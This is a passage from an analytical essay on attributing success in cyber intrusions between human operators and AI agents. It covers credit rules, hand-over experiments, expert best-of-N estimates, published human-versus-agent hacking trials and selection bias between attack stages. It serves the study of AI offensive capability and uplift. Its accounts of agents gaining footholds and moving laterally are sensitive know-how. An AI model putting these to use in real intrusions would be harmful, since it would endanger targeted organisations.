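The system's reliability is a linear function of each component's reliability, so the removal effect is the stage's importance multiplied by the drop in reliability at that stage. For initial access, this is 0.36 × (0.6 − 0.3), or 0.108. For lateral movement, it is 0.27 × (0.8 − 0.4), which is also 0.108.

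The two measures differ most at privilege escalation, which has the highest Birnbaum importance for the team but no removal effect, because the agent does nothing there. A stage's Birnbaum importance depends only on the other stages, so it shows where a change would make the most difference, regardless of who performs the stage now. In a series system, the least reliable stage always has the highest importance. For the operator alone, that stage is initial access, but it becomes privilege escalation once the agent has improved initial access and lateral movement.

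Rausand also defines the "improvement potential", which is the gain from making one component perfect. For this team, it is 0.216 at privilege escalation, which would double the chance of success, and only 0.054 at lateral movement. Since no real component is perfect, he also defines a "credible improvement potential", which uses the best achievable reliability instead. If the agent's probabilities are the best available, the lone operator's credible improvement potential is 0.054 at both initial access and lateral movement, the same as the gain from adding the agent at either stage alone.

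Another of Rausand's measures, "risk achievement worth", compares the system's ordinary probability of failure with its probability of failure when one component has failed. In a series system this measure is the same for every component, because the failure of any one stops the whole system. Similarly, an analyst who asks only whether an intrusion could have happened without a stage will get the same answer for every necessary stage, however easy or difficult each was.

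*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) reviews a larger family of measures. When engineers know how the components fit together but not how reliable they are, they can judge a component's importance only by its position in the system. All components of a series system have equivalent positions, so this approach would give every stage equal credit, as counting stages does. Counting may therefore be defensible when no probabilities are available.

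Szajowski and Średnicka also separate measures for planning improvements from measures for finding the probable cause of a past failure. They report that engineers have not agreed on one way to determine importance. Birnbaum's measure is a planning measure. It can help an evaluator decide which stage to watch as agents improve, but it can't establish what decided a particular past intrusion.

### Swapping stages one at a time

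The fifth rule starts with the operator's chain, replaces its stages with the team's one at a time, and credits each stage with the gain from replacing it.

| Order of the swaps | Success after the first swap | Gain from the first swap | Success after the second swap | Gain from the second swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access, then lateral movement | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.216 | 0.108 |
| Lateral movement, then initial access | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.216 | 0.108 |

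The gains always add up to 0.162, so this rule divides the whole uplift without double counting. But the first swap adds 0.054 and the second adds 0.108, whichever stage comes first, because doubling 0.108 adds more than doubling 0.054. Initial access therefore gets a third of the uplift if it is swapped first and two thirds if it is swapped second.

Even when the agent is clearly better at one stage, the order in which the stages change can reverse which one appears more valuable. Suppose the agent raises initial access from 0.3 to 0.9, so that the team succeeds with probability 0.324. If initial access changes first, it earns 0.108 and lateral movement earns 0.162. If lateral movement changes first, it earns 0.054 and initial access earns 0.216.

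Analysts in other fields have the same difficulty. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with financial forecasts, describes changing the inputs in sequence as exact along the chosen path but dependent on the order. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) study changes in systems such as supply chains by replacing old causal mechanisms with new ones in turn. They warn that the result may be arbitrary because it depends on which mechanisms have already changed. A common solution, also used in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), is to average each gain over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which here is 0.081 for each of the two stages.

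Sometimes there is a reason to prefer one order. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method that changes mechanisms in causal order, starting with the earliest. In an intrusion, this means swapping the stages in the order of the attack, which gives initial access a credit of 0.054 and lateral movement 0.108. This method requires far fewer estimates than averaging over orders. A chain of 14 tactics has 16,384 possible combinations of human and AI stages, but a single order uses only 15 of them. The saving hardly matters if evaluators can multiply stage probabilities instead of measuring each combination separately.

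The order in which attackers actually get new help is often more useful for dividing credit than the order of the attack, because the swaps are changes to the team, not events in the intrusion. Suppose agents that double the chance of initial access are already widely available, and a developer is about to release one that doubles the chance of lateral movement. The new agent would add 0.108 to the chance of success for operators like this one. That is twice the 0.054 it would have added if it had come out first, because attackers now already have help with initial access.

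The order makes no difference on a logarithmic scale, where each swap adds log 2 whether it comes first or second, so Murray and colleagues' Shapley values reduce to the logarithms of the ratios. Budhathoki and colleagues use a similar method to explain a change in all the variables of a system together. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a logarithmic measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, because it splits into a separate term for each mechanism. They can't split a change in one outcome variable this way, so the order matters in that case.

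### Choosing a rule

An analyst should choose the rule by the question she wants to answer.

| Rule | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the work | Agent did 50% of stages, 90% of commands, 11% of hours | How much of the labour did each contributor do? |
| First or last step | All to the operator, or all to the agent | Who started the intrusion, or who finished it? |
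| Stage ratios | Half to initial access, half to lateral movement | Which stages account for the proportional increase in success? |
| Removal effects | 0.108 for each of the two stages | How much would success fall if the agent stopped helping at this stage alone? |
| One-at-a-time swaps | 0.054 for the first, 0.108 for the second | How much does help with one more stage add to the help attackers already have? |

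When the five rules are used to predict what a different team would achieve, they all assume that the probability of passing one stage can change without affecting the others. Budhathoki and colleagues make this assumption explicit by treating each causal mechanism as able to change by itself. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's measure, as he defines it, can't be used when components depend on each other. The equation for stage ratios still holds when stages are dependent, because it only compares two measured chains, but the ratio at a stage may reflect something the agent did earlier. Evaluators can test the assumption with experiments on hand-overs between human and agent. For example, the removal effect of 0.108 at initial access is correct only if the agent still passes lateral movement with probability 0.8 when it starts from a foothold that the operator gained.

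## When control passes between human and agent

A hand-over occurs when control passes between the operator and the agent. Whoever takes over starts from the state the other left, and their success rate covers only the attempts that reached the hand-over. Both facts affect how much credit each can be given.

### Operators who open the way

In a hypothetical intrusion with two stages, the attacker gets a foothold and then reaches the goal from it. The operator gets a foothold on 50% of targets and the agent on 5%. From a foothold, the operator reaches the goal 10% of the time and the agent 40%. We assume for now that a foothold is equally useful whoever gained it.

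| Who gets the foothold | Who continues | Footholds per 1,000 targets | Successes per 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Agent | 500 | 200 |
| Operator | Operator | 500 | 50 |
| Agent | Agent | 50 | 20 |
| Agent | Operator | 50 | 5 |

In the best team, the operator gains a foothold and the agent continues from there, and the team succeeds on 20% of targets. The agent succeeds on 40% of the 500 targets where it starts from a foothold, so an observer might report its success rate as 40%. The agent never acts on the other 500. If it started from outside, it would succeed on 2% of targets. The 40% rate applies to an attacker who already has access, for example through a stolen password, while the 2% rate applies to one who relies on the agent to get in.

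The operator succeeds 5% of the time alone, the agent 2%, and the two together 20%. Adding the agent therefore multiplies the operator's success rate by 4, and adding the operator multiplies the agent's by 10. Both multiples are correct because they start from different baselines, but neither measures a share of the credit. In percentage points, the agent adds 15 and the operator adds 18, which together exceed the 20 points that the team has to divide.

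Each partner's multiple is their success rate at the stage they handle, divided by the other partner's rate at that stage. The operator's multiple of 10 is 50% divided by 5%, so it depends as much on the agent's weakness at gaining a foothold as on her own skill. If a newer agent could gain a foothold on 25% of targets, it would succeed alone on 10% of targets and her multiple would fall to 2, even though she would be doing the same work and the team would still succeed on 20%.

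A developer deciding whether to release the agent should care mostly about the factor of 4, since operators who can get into networks already exist. The factor of 10 matters more to defenders, because it indicates how much they could gain by denying the agent a foothold established by a human.

### Operators who finish

In another team, the agent starts and the operator takes over for the last stage. The agent reaches that stage in 30% of runs. The operator then completes it 90% of the time, while the agent would complete it 10% of the time. The team therefore succeeds in 27% of runs, and the agent alone would succeed in 3%.

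An average-progress score barely shows this difference. Suppose the intrusion has ten stages, and the 70% of runs that stop early complete four on average. The agent alone then averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.03 × 1, or 5.53 stages. With the operator finishing, the average is 5.77. The score rises from 55% to 58% of the stages, while the success rate rises ninefold.

The score can also rise when nothing important has changed. If a new version of the agent completed five stages instead of four in the runs that stop early, its average would rise by 0.7, nearly three times the increase from the operator's help, but its success rate would still be 3%. Evaluators who want to know what a team could do should therefore have a person try to finish some of the runs that reach a late stage.

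The ninefold increase measures what the operator adds to the agent. To measure what the agent adds to the operator, evaluators also need to know how often she would have reached the last stage alone. If she would have reached it in 20% of runs, she would have succeeded in 18% without the agent, and the agent raised her success rate by half, to 27%.

Finishing takes less of an operator's time than opening. Given 1,000 targets, an operator who handles the opening stage has to attempt all of them and gets 200 successes, or one for every five attempts. An operator who handles the finishing stage works on only the 300 runs that reach her and gets 270 successes. If agent runs are cheap, one skilled finisher could complete many more intrusions than one skilled opener, provided finishing takes no longer per attempt than opening.

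*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) gives an idea of where an agent might need a person to finish its work. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The better version of ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built for the study, came second overall. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS struggled with the interface and reported only minor faults in the tool. The professionals gave up on an old server that modern browsers would not open, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

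A mixed team of humans and agents might have succeeded in both places, but the study didn't test any. The models date from 2025, and Lin and colleagues expected that agents able to use graphical interfaces would soon overcome much of the difficulty, so an operator's value in finishing the work can disappear as quickly as her value in starting it.

### Approvals and corrections

An operator may also stay involved throughout a run without ever taking full control, and the log might record fifty interventions. To work out what these contributed, an analyst has to separate at least four kinds of intervention and compare each with what would have happened without it.

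| What the operator does | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Gives permission | Approves a command that the agent has proposed | Automatic approval |
| Chooses a direction | Tells the agent to concentrate on one server | The agent's own choice |
| Corrects an error | Points out that a login has failed | The agent continuing with its mistake |
| Does technical work | Gains administrator rights herself | The agent's attempt at the same stage |

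Errors of the third kind do happen. ARTEMIS reported more false findings than any of the professionals. In one case it reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

Permission is the easiest kind of human contribution to overrate. If an operator approves every request, a program that always answers yes could replace her without changing the success rate, even when the agent can't continue without approval. Some manual chores are also easy to overrate. When Sperisen and colleagues at RAND tested agents on hacking challenges, a person had to step in when a program hung, but this required no knowledge of cybersecurity.

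In at least one setting, people approved almost everything an AI assistant suggested. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges. The researchers gave them an AI assistant that suggested commands, and recorded 2,299 messages. Participants rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. When the assistant proposed next steps, they took a median of 14 seconds to agree or go ahead. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and judged that users were often just passing text between the AI and the computer. Before the contest, most participants had said they preferred to understand a command before running it.

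But a low rejection rate does not prove that approvals are worthless. Suppose an agent proposes 50 commands per run, and in 20% of runs one of these would alert the company and end the intrusion. The operator catches half of these mistakes, so she refuses one command in every ten runs, or 0.2% of all commands. This raises the share of runs that avoid a fatal mistake from 80% to 90%, which increases the success rate by an eighth. The value of her approvals depends on which commands she refuses, which the rejection rate doesn't measure.

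Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, using the same AI models that the participants had. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. This suggests that many participants added little to what the models could do, or held them back, which the researchers attribute to poor prompts and missing context. But the comparison changed more than the human's role, because the agents could run commands directly and had up to three attempts at each challenge, whereas participants had to run the commands and report the results. A cleaner test would keep the same agent and replace only the human approvals.

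Choosing a direction and supplying facts seem to matter more. Strong players told the assistant what they had noticed, such as a suspicious delay in a server's replies, which steered it towards a plausible approach. Participants who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. These were different people, so some of the gap may come from general ability.

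A report that an agent needed little human input is hard to interpret unless we know whether the humans gave routine permissions or made the decisions that determined the result. Anthropic says that in the espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025, its model required human input "at a few key moments", but that input could have been of either kind.

### Hints on the university network

A hint gives the agent direction but leaves it the technical work. Lin and colleagues used hints to find out why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws that the professionals found. They chose four such flaws and had the agent look for each one again with five levels of help, ranging from a detailed hint to only being told which computer to examine. The agent had one run of up to two hours at each level.

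| Flaw | High | Medium | Low | Information only | Computer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server that accepted forged senders | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Database exposed through a web page | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Web form that stored malicious code | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Remote-control tool open without a login | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |

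The agent found every flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it mainly lacked the ability to recognise where a flaw was, and could do the technical work once it knew. The results lean towards that conclusion. With the three stronger levels of hint, the agent found the target in 7 of 12 runs, compared with 1 of 8 with the two weaker levels. If hint strength made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the stronger hints would occur about one time in twenty.

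More detailed hints did not always help, though. The agent found the remote-control flaw when told only which computer to examine, but missed it with the most detailed hint. The paper is inconsistent about this flaw, since its text says the agent found it at the high and medium hint levels. With only one run per level, luck could explain much of the variation. The researchers had also picked flaws that the agent missed the first time, so hints probably helped more here than they would for a typical flaw.

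If an operator gave such a hint during a real intrusion, the agent would issue every command, and from the log it would seem to deserve all the credit. Yet even the weakest hint on this network narrowed the search from about 8,000 computers to one. This suggests a way to measure human help, by counting the bits of information it provides. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one computer from 8,000 is worth about 13 bits, because 2¹³ is roughly 8,000.

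### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues tried to estimate how often an agent would succeed unaided at a task it was failing even with milestones, in the same paper that introduced the milestone method. Their method, expert best-of-N, lets a human expert choose among the agent's own ideas and counts each choice as help.

At each step, the agent's model writes N possible next messages. A program sorts them by how probable the model considers each one. The expert reads down the list and picks the first message that she thinks will make progress. If that is message number i, her choice costs

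bits = log₂(i × (i + 1))

A cost of b bits multiplies the estimated chance of unaided success by 2⁻ᵇ, which here is 1 / (i × (i + 1)).

| Message chosen | Cost in bits | Factor in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| Second | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| Third | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| Fourth | 4.3 | 1/20 |

Each factor is the probability of the expert's choice at one step, if we model that choice as a random draw from a list. The probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list and fall further down it. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the factors for all the steps.

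The first row is a problem because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the estimate halves even when the expert takes the agent's first suggestion and therefore changes nothing. An agent that always succeeds in ten steps would need no help, but its estimated chance of success would be 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

They explain the error using importance sampling, a statistical method that studies rare events by making them happen more often and then correcting for it. The right correction at each step is the probability that the agent would take the action by itself, divided by the probability that it takes that action when the expert chooses. If nearly every message makes progress, this ratio should be close to 1, but the method's factor can never exceed 1/2.

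A short calculation shows which steps cause the most trouble. Suppose a fixed share of messages make progress, the list is as long as the expert needs, and good messages are no more likely to be near the top than bad ones. The average factor is then:

| Share of messages that make progress | Average factor in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.96% |

The method works quite well for hard steps and badly for easy ones. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of twenty steps, and any failure ends the run, it has a 12% chance of passing them all. The method would estimate that chance at about 1 in 4 million. A long intrusion with many routine steps is therefore about the worst case for the method.

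Højmark and colleagues tested the method on the ten tasks they had used for milestones. An expert guided the agent through three runs of each task, choosing from 16 messages at each step. The estimate was below the agent's real success rate on every task. These are five of them:

| Task | Unaided success, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 0.4% |
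| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% |
| Volume of freon | 91% | 0.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% |
| Modify and rerun a program | 3% | 0.8% |

The repeated doubling task, in which the agent submits a number and keeps doubling it, has eight milestones. Taking the first choice at every milestone gives 1/2⁸, or 0.4%, which matches the estimate in the table. The expert may therefore have contributed nothing.

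The method also ranked the tasks in the wrong order. The program task was by far the hardest for the agent, yet its estimated chance of success was higher than those for doubling and freon. The researchers also left failed guided runs out of the average, because a failure would have counted as infinitely many bits. Excluding them should have made the estimates too high, but they were still too low.

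Changing the formula would not fully solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each step adds at least one bit to the total but hardly affects the chance of success. With enough of them, the easy task requires as many bits as a hard one, so no formula could convert that total into the right probability of success for both.

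The method works for tasks without clear milestones, and it can reveal abilities that the agent rarely shows by itself. But it gives the expert a large share of the credit for agreeing with the agent. In a safety test this error is dangerous, because it makes an agent look more dependent on people than it is. Instead of assigning a value to the expert's help, evaluators can let the agent's own first choice stand at randomly selected steps and measure how much the success rate falls.

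### A hand-over experiment

The same approach works for whole stages. Evaluators can vary who does the early stages and where control passes, and measure how far each combination gets. It matters that each partner continues from states the other produced, because if evaluators prepare the starting state themselves, the results can't show whether the operator's footholds are better than the agent's.

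Footholds may well differ. The agent may have raised suspicion on the way in, or reached a computer that leads nowhere useful. The two-stage example assumed that the agent succeeds 40% of the time from any foothold. An experiment might find this instead:

| Who gained the foothold | Success when the operator continues | Success when the agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10% | 40% |
| Agent | 8% | 20% |

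The team that starts with the operator still succeeds on 20% of targets, but the agent alone now succeeds on only 1%, so the operator's multiple is 20 rather than 10. She gains ten times as many footholds as the agent, and the agent is twice as likely to succeed from one of hers as from one of its own. This second factor is state quality, which a pass-or-fail record of the first stage doesn't capture. It also depends on who takes over, since the operator is only 1.25 times as likely to succeed from her own footholds as from the agent's.

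With four stages, there are 16 ways to assign the operator or the agent to each. Allowing at most one hand-over leaves eight. Writing H for a stage the human does and A for one the agent does, they are:

HHHH, HHHA, HHAA, HAAA, AAAA, AAAH, AAHH and AHHH

Comparing neighbours in this list separates skill at a stage from the quality of the state left for the next one. HHHA and HHAA, for example, differ only in who does the third stage. Suppose the operator passes that stage 50% of the time and the agent 80%. The agent then passes the fourth stage 80% of the time from the operator's states but 60% of the time from its own. The chance of passing both stages is 40% for HHHA and 48% for HHAA. The agent is 1.6 times as likely to pass the third stage, but using it there raises the chance of passing both by a factor of only 1.2, because it passes the fourth stage three quarters as often from its own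 states as from the operator's.

These comparisons are fair only if all the conditions use the same networks and control passes at randomly chosen points. Real operators probably step in when the agent gets stuck, so the runs they take over would tend to be harder than the rest. An analyst who compared the two groups might conclude that the operators had made things worse.

On a simulated network, evaluators can copy the state at a hand-over. If the operator and the agent each continue from a copy, any difference in their success rates comes from what they do next or from luck. Copying also reduces the operator's work. A run in which she does all four stages provides the starting states for HHHA, HHAA and HAAA, so one full set of the eight conditions requires her to do 10 stages instead of 16, if every stage succeeds.

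A hand-over between operator and agent can transfer information as well as access. An agent that takes over from an operator may have no record of which password she used or what she has already tried. Evaluators can measure the effect of this missing information by giving the agent her notes in half of the hand-overs. Even without notes, some information may remain in the network. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model exploit progress that a different model had left behind, which saved time and money. They warn that such attacks could make attribution harder. Leftover progress also makes it essential to reset a test network completely between unrelated runs.

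The eight conditions leave out some plausible teams. An operator who opens the way and returns to finish would need two hand-overs (HAAH), and the alternating team in the section on credit rules would need three. Evaluators could predict these teams' results from the eight conditions only with an added assumption, such as that success at a stage depends on who did the previous stage and not on anyone before that. Including every team with two hand-overs would raise the number of conditions to 14, only two fewer than the full 16. Allowing at most one hand-over makes a bigger difference for longer chains, because n stages then need 2n conditions instead of 2ⁿ. For ten stages, that is 20 instead of 1,024.

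Evaluators still need many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 76 runs in each condition, or 608 for eight conditions and 1,216 for sixteen. An operator takes part in all but one of the conditions. Lin and colleagues paid each professional $2,000 for at least ten hours of work. At that price per run, operators for the eight conditions would cost just over $1 million, although sharing saved states would reduce this.

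Evaluators can reset an agent between runs, but a human operator who has solved a network once will remember it and be faster the second time. Evaluators therefore need either many operators or many networks of similar difficulty.

Measuring state quality can take even more attempts. To distinguish the 40% from the 20% in the foothold table, the evaluators need about 82 footholds from each partner. The operator would need about 164 attempts to produce them, while the agent, which gets in 5% of the time, would need about 1,640.

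### Human and agent trials so far

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested people, agents and mixed teams on the same targets and published results for each stage, though several come close in some respects.

Some studies, including the one of the university network, have compared people with agents but had no mixed teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest of this kind, in which 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one challenge. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of all registered teams, and four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Contests like this measure how well an agent does by itself, but not how much it helps a person.

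*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges. The AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among the elite, while less skilled teams had weaker results. As far as the report indicates, the company did not assign the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others to begin with.

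The best-controlled evidence on how AI help affects people comes from a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, and half of the participants had access to AI chatbots. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimated effects on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI.

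This trial did find a difference between stages, with novices gaining most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people basic skills or the motivation to continue rather than improve their performance throughout. Here the AI helped the human get started, the reverse of the first example in this section. The larger gain for novices seems to contradict the Hack The Box result, but a chatbot that explains things and an agent that needs direction may help different people. The RAND comparison between the two groups is also too uncertain to settle the matter.

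Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to agents using newer models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and little oversight. Together, the two RAND studies cover people working alone, people working with AI, and agents working almost alone.

| Study | People without AI | People with AI | Agents working mostly alone | Main unit of comparison |
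|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | Yes | No | Yes | Challenge |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Flaw found |
| Tang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Challenge |
| Hack The Box, reported by Mitchell | Yes | Yes | No | Challenge |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with chatbots | No | Attack chain and its questions |
| Sperisen and colleagues | No | No | Yes, with newer models | Challenge |

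The second RAND study used more capable models than the first and let them act for themselves instead of answering questions. Either change could explain much of the improvement, so the studies don't show that the human participants held the AI back. To test that, RAND would have to give the newer agents to a new group of participants and compare their results with those of the same agents working alone.

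Adding one hand-over after the first stage would turn this into a small version of the hand-over experiment, with four conditions. Three of the four would involve a person, which at 76 runs each makes 228 human runs. That is more than the number of participants in the RAND trial, although each participant could attempt more than one network.

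## How dependence between stages misleads

In a hand-over experiment, an agent may do worse from its own footholds than from an operator's. One possible explanation is state quality, meaning that the agent leaves itself a poor starting point. Another is that the agent entered networks the operator could not have, and those networks are harder at every later stage. Both explanations can produce the same counts, but only the first is a fault in the agent's work.

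The chain rule allows for dependence between stages, but an analyst can still make errors by comparing one factor between two groups of attackers, or by multiplying factors that come from different groups of targets.

### Four sources of dependence

Stages are dependent if passing one changes the odds of passing another. In an intrusion this can happen for at least four reasons.

Some targets are weak throughout. A company that leaves old flaws unpatched on its website probably does the same on its internal servers, so an intruder who got in through the website has reason to expect flaws on the servers too.

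Some attackers are skilled at every stage. Suppose half the operators in a trial are experts who pass each of two stages 80% of the time, and half are novices who pass each 20% of the time. On average, 34% of the operators will pass both stages. Multiplying the average pass rates of 50% at each stage gives only 25%, because it ignores that the same people tend to pass both.

The quality of one stage's result also affects the next stage. A foothold on an administrator's computer, for example, makes the next stage easier than one on a receptionist's. Similarly, in the models of Murray and colleagues, better reconnaissance counts towards initial access.

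Finally, the first stage can count as a pass even if the intruder raised an alarm that makes later stages harder to complete. The defenders may now be watching, or they may remove the intruder an hour later.

Weak targets and skilled attackers exist before the intrusion starts. Passing the first stage only reveals them, so whoever passed it deserves neither credit nor blame for their effect on the second. The quality of the state left by the first stage, and any alarms raised, result from how the operator or agent carried it out, so its credit should reflect them. These two cases are hard to tell apart because a table of passes and failures looks the same in both.

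### Soft and hard targets

Suppose evaluators compare two groups of attacks, or "arms". Each intrusion has two stages, gaining a foothold and reaching the goal from it. In one arm, an operator does both stages. In the other, an agent gains the foothold and the same operator continues from there. Each arm consists of attacks on 1,000 companies, half of them soft targets and half hard.

The operator gains a foothold on 80% of soft targets and 10% of hard ones. The agent gains one on 90% of soft targets and 70% of hard ones. From a foothold, the operator reaches the goal on 80% of soft targets and 20% of hard ones, whoever gained the foothold.

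| | Soft targets | Hard targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked in each arm | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Operator alone: foothold | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Operator alone: goal | 320 | 10 | 330 |
| Team: foothold | 450 | 350 | 800 |
| Team: goal | 360 | 70 | 430 |

The team succeeds on 43% of targets and the operator alone on 33%, a ratio of 1.30. All of the improvement comes from the first stage, because the agent does nothing at the second stage and its footholds are as good as the operator's.

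The operator reaches the goal from 330 of 450 footholds (73%) when she works alone, but from 430 of 800 (54%) when she works with the agent. An analyst who saw only these totals would conclude that the agent lowers her success rate at the second stage, when in fact it has no effect there.

The operator is just as good as before on each kind of target, but the mix of targets she faces has changed. When she works alone, she rarely gets into hard targets, so 89% of her footholds are on soft ones. In the team, only 56% are. This is selection between stages, in which the mix of targets or attackers changes because only some of them pass each stage.

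The stage-ratio rule gives the second stage negative credit because of the changed mix. The ratio is 1.78 at the first stage and 0.73 at the second, and their natural logarithms are +0.58 and −0.31. Before rounding, these add up to 0.26, the logarithm of 1.30, so the arithmetic is correct. As shares of the uplift, they are 217% and −117%, and the negative share wrongly implies harm at the second stage.

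Alarms could have produced the same totals. Suppose that all 1,000 companies are alike, that the operator reaches the goal from 73% of footholds, and that the agent alerts the company in 27% of its entries, which ends the intrusion. The team would again have 800 footholds and 430 successes. A quieter agent would then raise the team's success rate from 43% to 59%, but it would make no difference if the totals came from a mix of soft and hard targets, because in that case the agent sets off no alarms. A developer who took the negative credit at face value could then spend months trying to fix a fault that the agent doesn't have.

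An agent that helped mainly on soft targets would cause a different error. If it gained a foothold on every soft target but still only 10% of the hard ones, the operator's success rate at the second stage would rise from 73% to 75%, and the agent would get credit at that stage despite doing nothing there. The error is larger in the main example because the agent helps most on targets where the second stage is hardest.

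### Prepared starts on random targets

The evaluators could instead measure the second stage from prepared starts, by picking companies at random from the full list, setting up a foothold on each, and letting the operator continue. Half the companies are soft, so she would reach the goal from 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%, of the footholds. The figure is the same for both arms, correctly, since the agent makes no difference at this stage.

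But multiplying the two stages' success rates now gives the wrong end-to-end rates, 22.5% (0.45 × 0.5) for the operator alone and 40% (0.8 × 0.5) for the team. The uplift appears to be a factor of 1.78, when it is actually 1.30. Full runs therefore give the right end-to-end uplift but a misleading second stage, and prepared starts on random targets do the opposite.

The size of the error follows from a standard identity. If p₁ and p₂ are the success probabilities at the two stages on a given target, then across all targets

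average of (p₁ × p₂) = (average p₁) × (average p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂

The covariance measures how strongly the two probabilities rise and fall together across targets. On soft targets, the operator's chance of success is 0.35 above average at the first stage and 0.30 above average at the second. On hard targets, both chances are below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105, the difference between 0.225 and 0.33. The agent's chance at the first stage is only 0.1 above or below its average, so the team's covariance is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, the difference between 0.40 and 0.43.

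Multiplying the stage success rates ignores the covariance between stages in both arms, which understates the operator's success by about a third but the team's by only 7%. The more evenly an agent performs across easy and difficult targets, the more this method exaggerates its value compared with an operator who succeeds mainly on easy ones.

### Why random assignment does not cure it

Evaluators who suspect an unfair comparison usually, and rightly, assign targets to the two arms at random, but this makes the arms alike only at the start. The example assumes random assignment, with 500 soft and 500 hard companies in each arm. By the second stage, the operator's arm contains only the targets she could enter, and the team's arm contains only those the agent could enter.

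A medical trial has the same weakness when doctors compare only the survivors. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that treatment and risk factors become dependent among people who survived to a given time, even if they were unrelated at the start. A bigger trial doesn't help, because the difference between the groups of survivors is real and more data only makes the estimate of it more precise.

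If the agent would gain a foothold on every target that the operator could enter, the 1,000 targets fall into three groups according to what would have happened in each arm.

| Who could gain a foothold | Targets | Operator's success from a foothold |
|---|---|---|
| Both the operator and the agent | 450 | 73% |
| Only the agent | 350 | 29% |
| Neither | 200 | Never tried |

On the 450 targets that both could enter, the operator reaches the goal 73% of the time in either arm. The team's second-stage rate falls to 54% because it also includes the 350 extra targets, where the rate is 29%. Those targets still give the team 100 additional successes.

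Unmeasured differences between participants can also distort comparisons of later stages. In the RAND trial of AI chatbots, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack chain. If the chatbot got weaker participants past those questions, the people attempting later questions with it would be less skilled on average than those attempting them without it. Comparing only participants who reached the later questions would then understate how much the chatbot helped on those questions.

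### The same problem in schools and medicine

Sociologists encountered this problem when they began to study education as a series of stages. In *Social Background and School Continuation Decisions*, Mare (1977) split the schooling of white American men into six transitions, from finishing elementary school to entering graduate school. He estimated the effect of family background at each transition using only the men who had made the previous one. His main survey covered about 33,500 men. The effects of parents' social and economic position fell sharply from the earliest transitions to the latest, and Mare attributed this to who had dropped out along the way.

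*Another Look at Educational Transitions* credits Mare with introducing the model to the field in 1980. In *Effectively Maintained Inequality*, Lucas (2001) wrote that weaker family effects at later transitions appeared to be a "nearly universal pattern".

The pattern could mean that family matters less to older students, but selection could also produce it. If poor children needed unusual talent to finish high school and rich children didn't, the poor students who reached the next transition would be more talented on average than the rich ones. Their talent would hide some of their remaining disadvantage, so family background would seem to matter less even if its effect on each student stayed the same.

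Mare's main survey had no measure of ability, so he added a sample of about 3,000 military veterans who had taken an aptitude test. But men with very high or very low ability were the least likely to have served, so that sample had its own selection problem.

The economists Cameron and Heckman (1998), in *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, questioned whether such data can support the usual interpretation. They found that this interpretation depends on arbitrary assumptions about how unmeasured differences are distributed, and that another model with fewer parameters could account for the same data. Similarly, a record of passes and failures in intrusions doesn't show how hard each target was, and different assumptions about that can change how much credit the agent gets.

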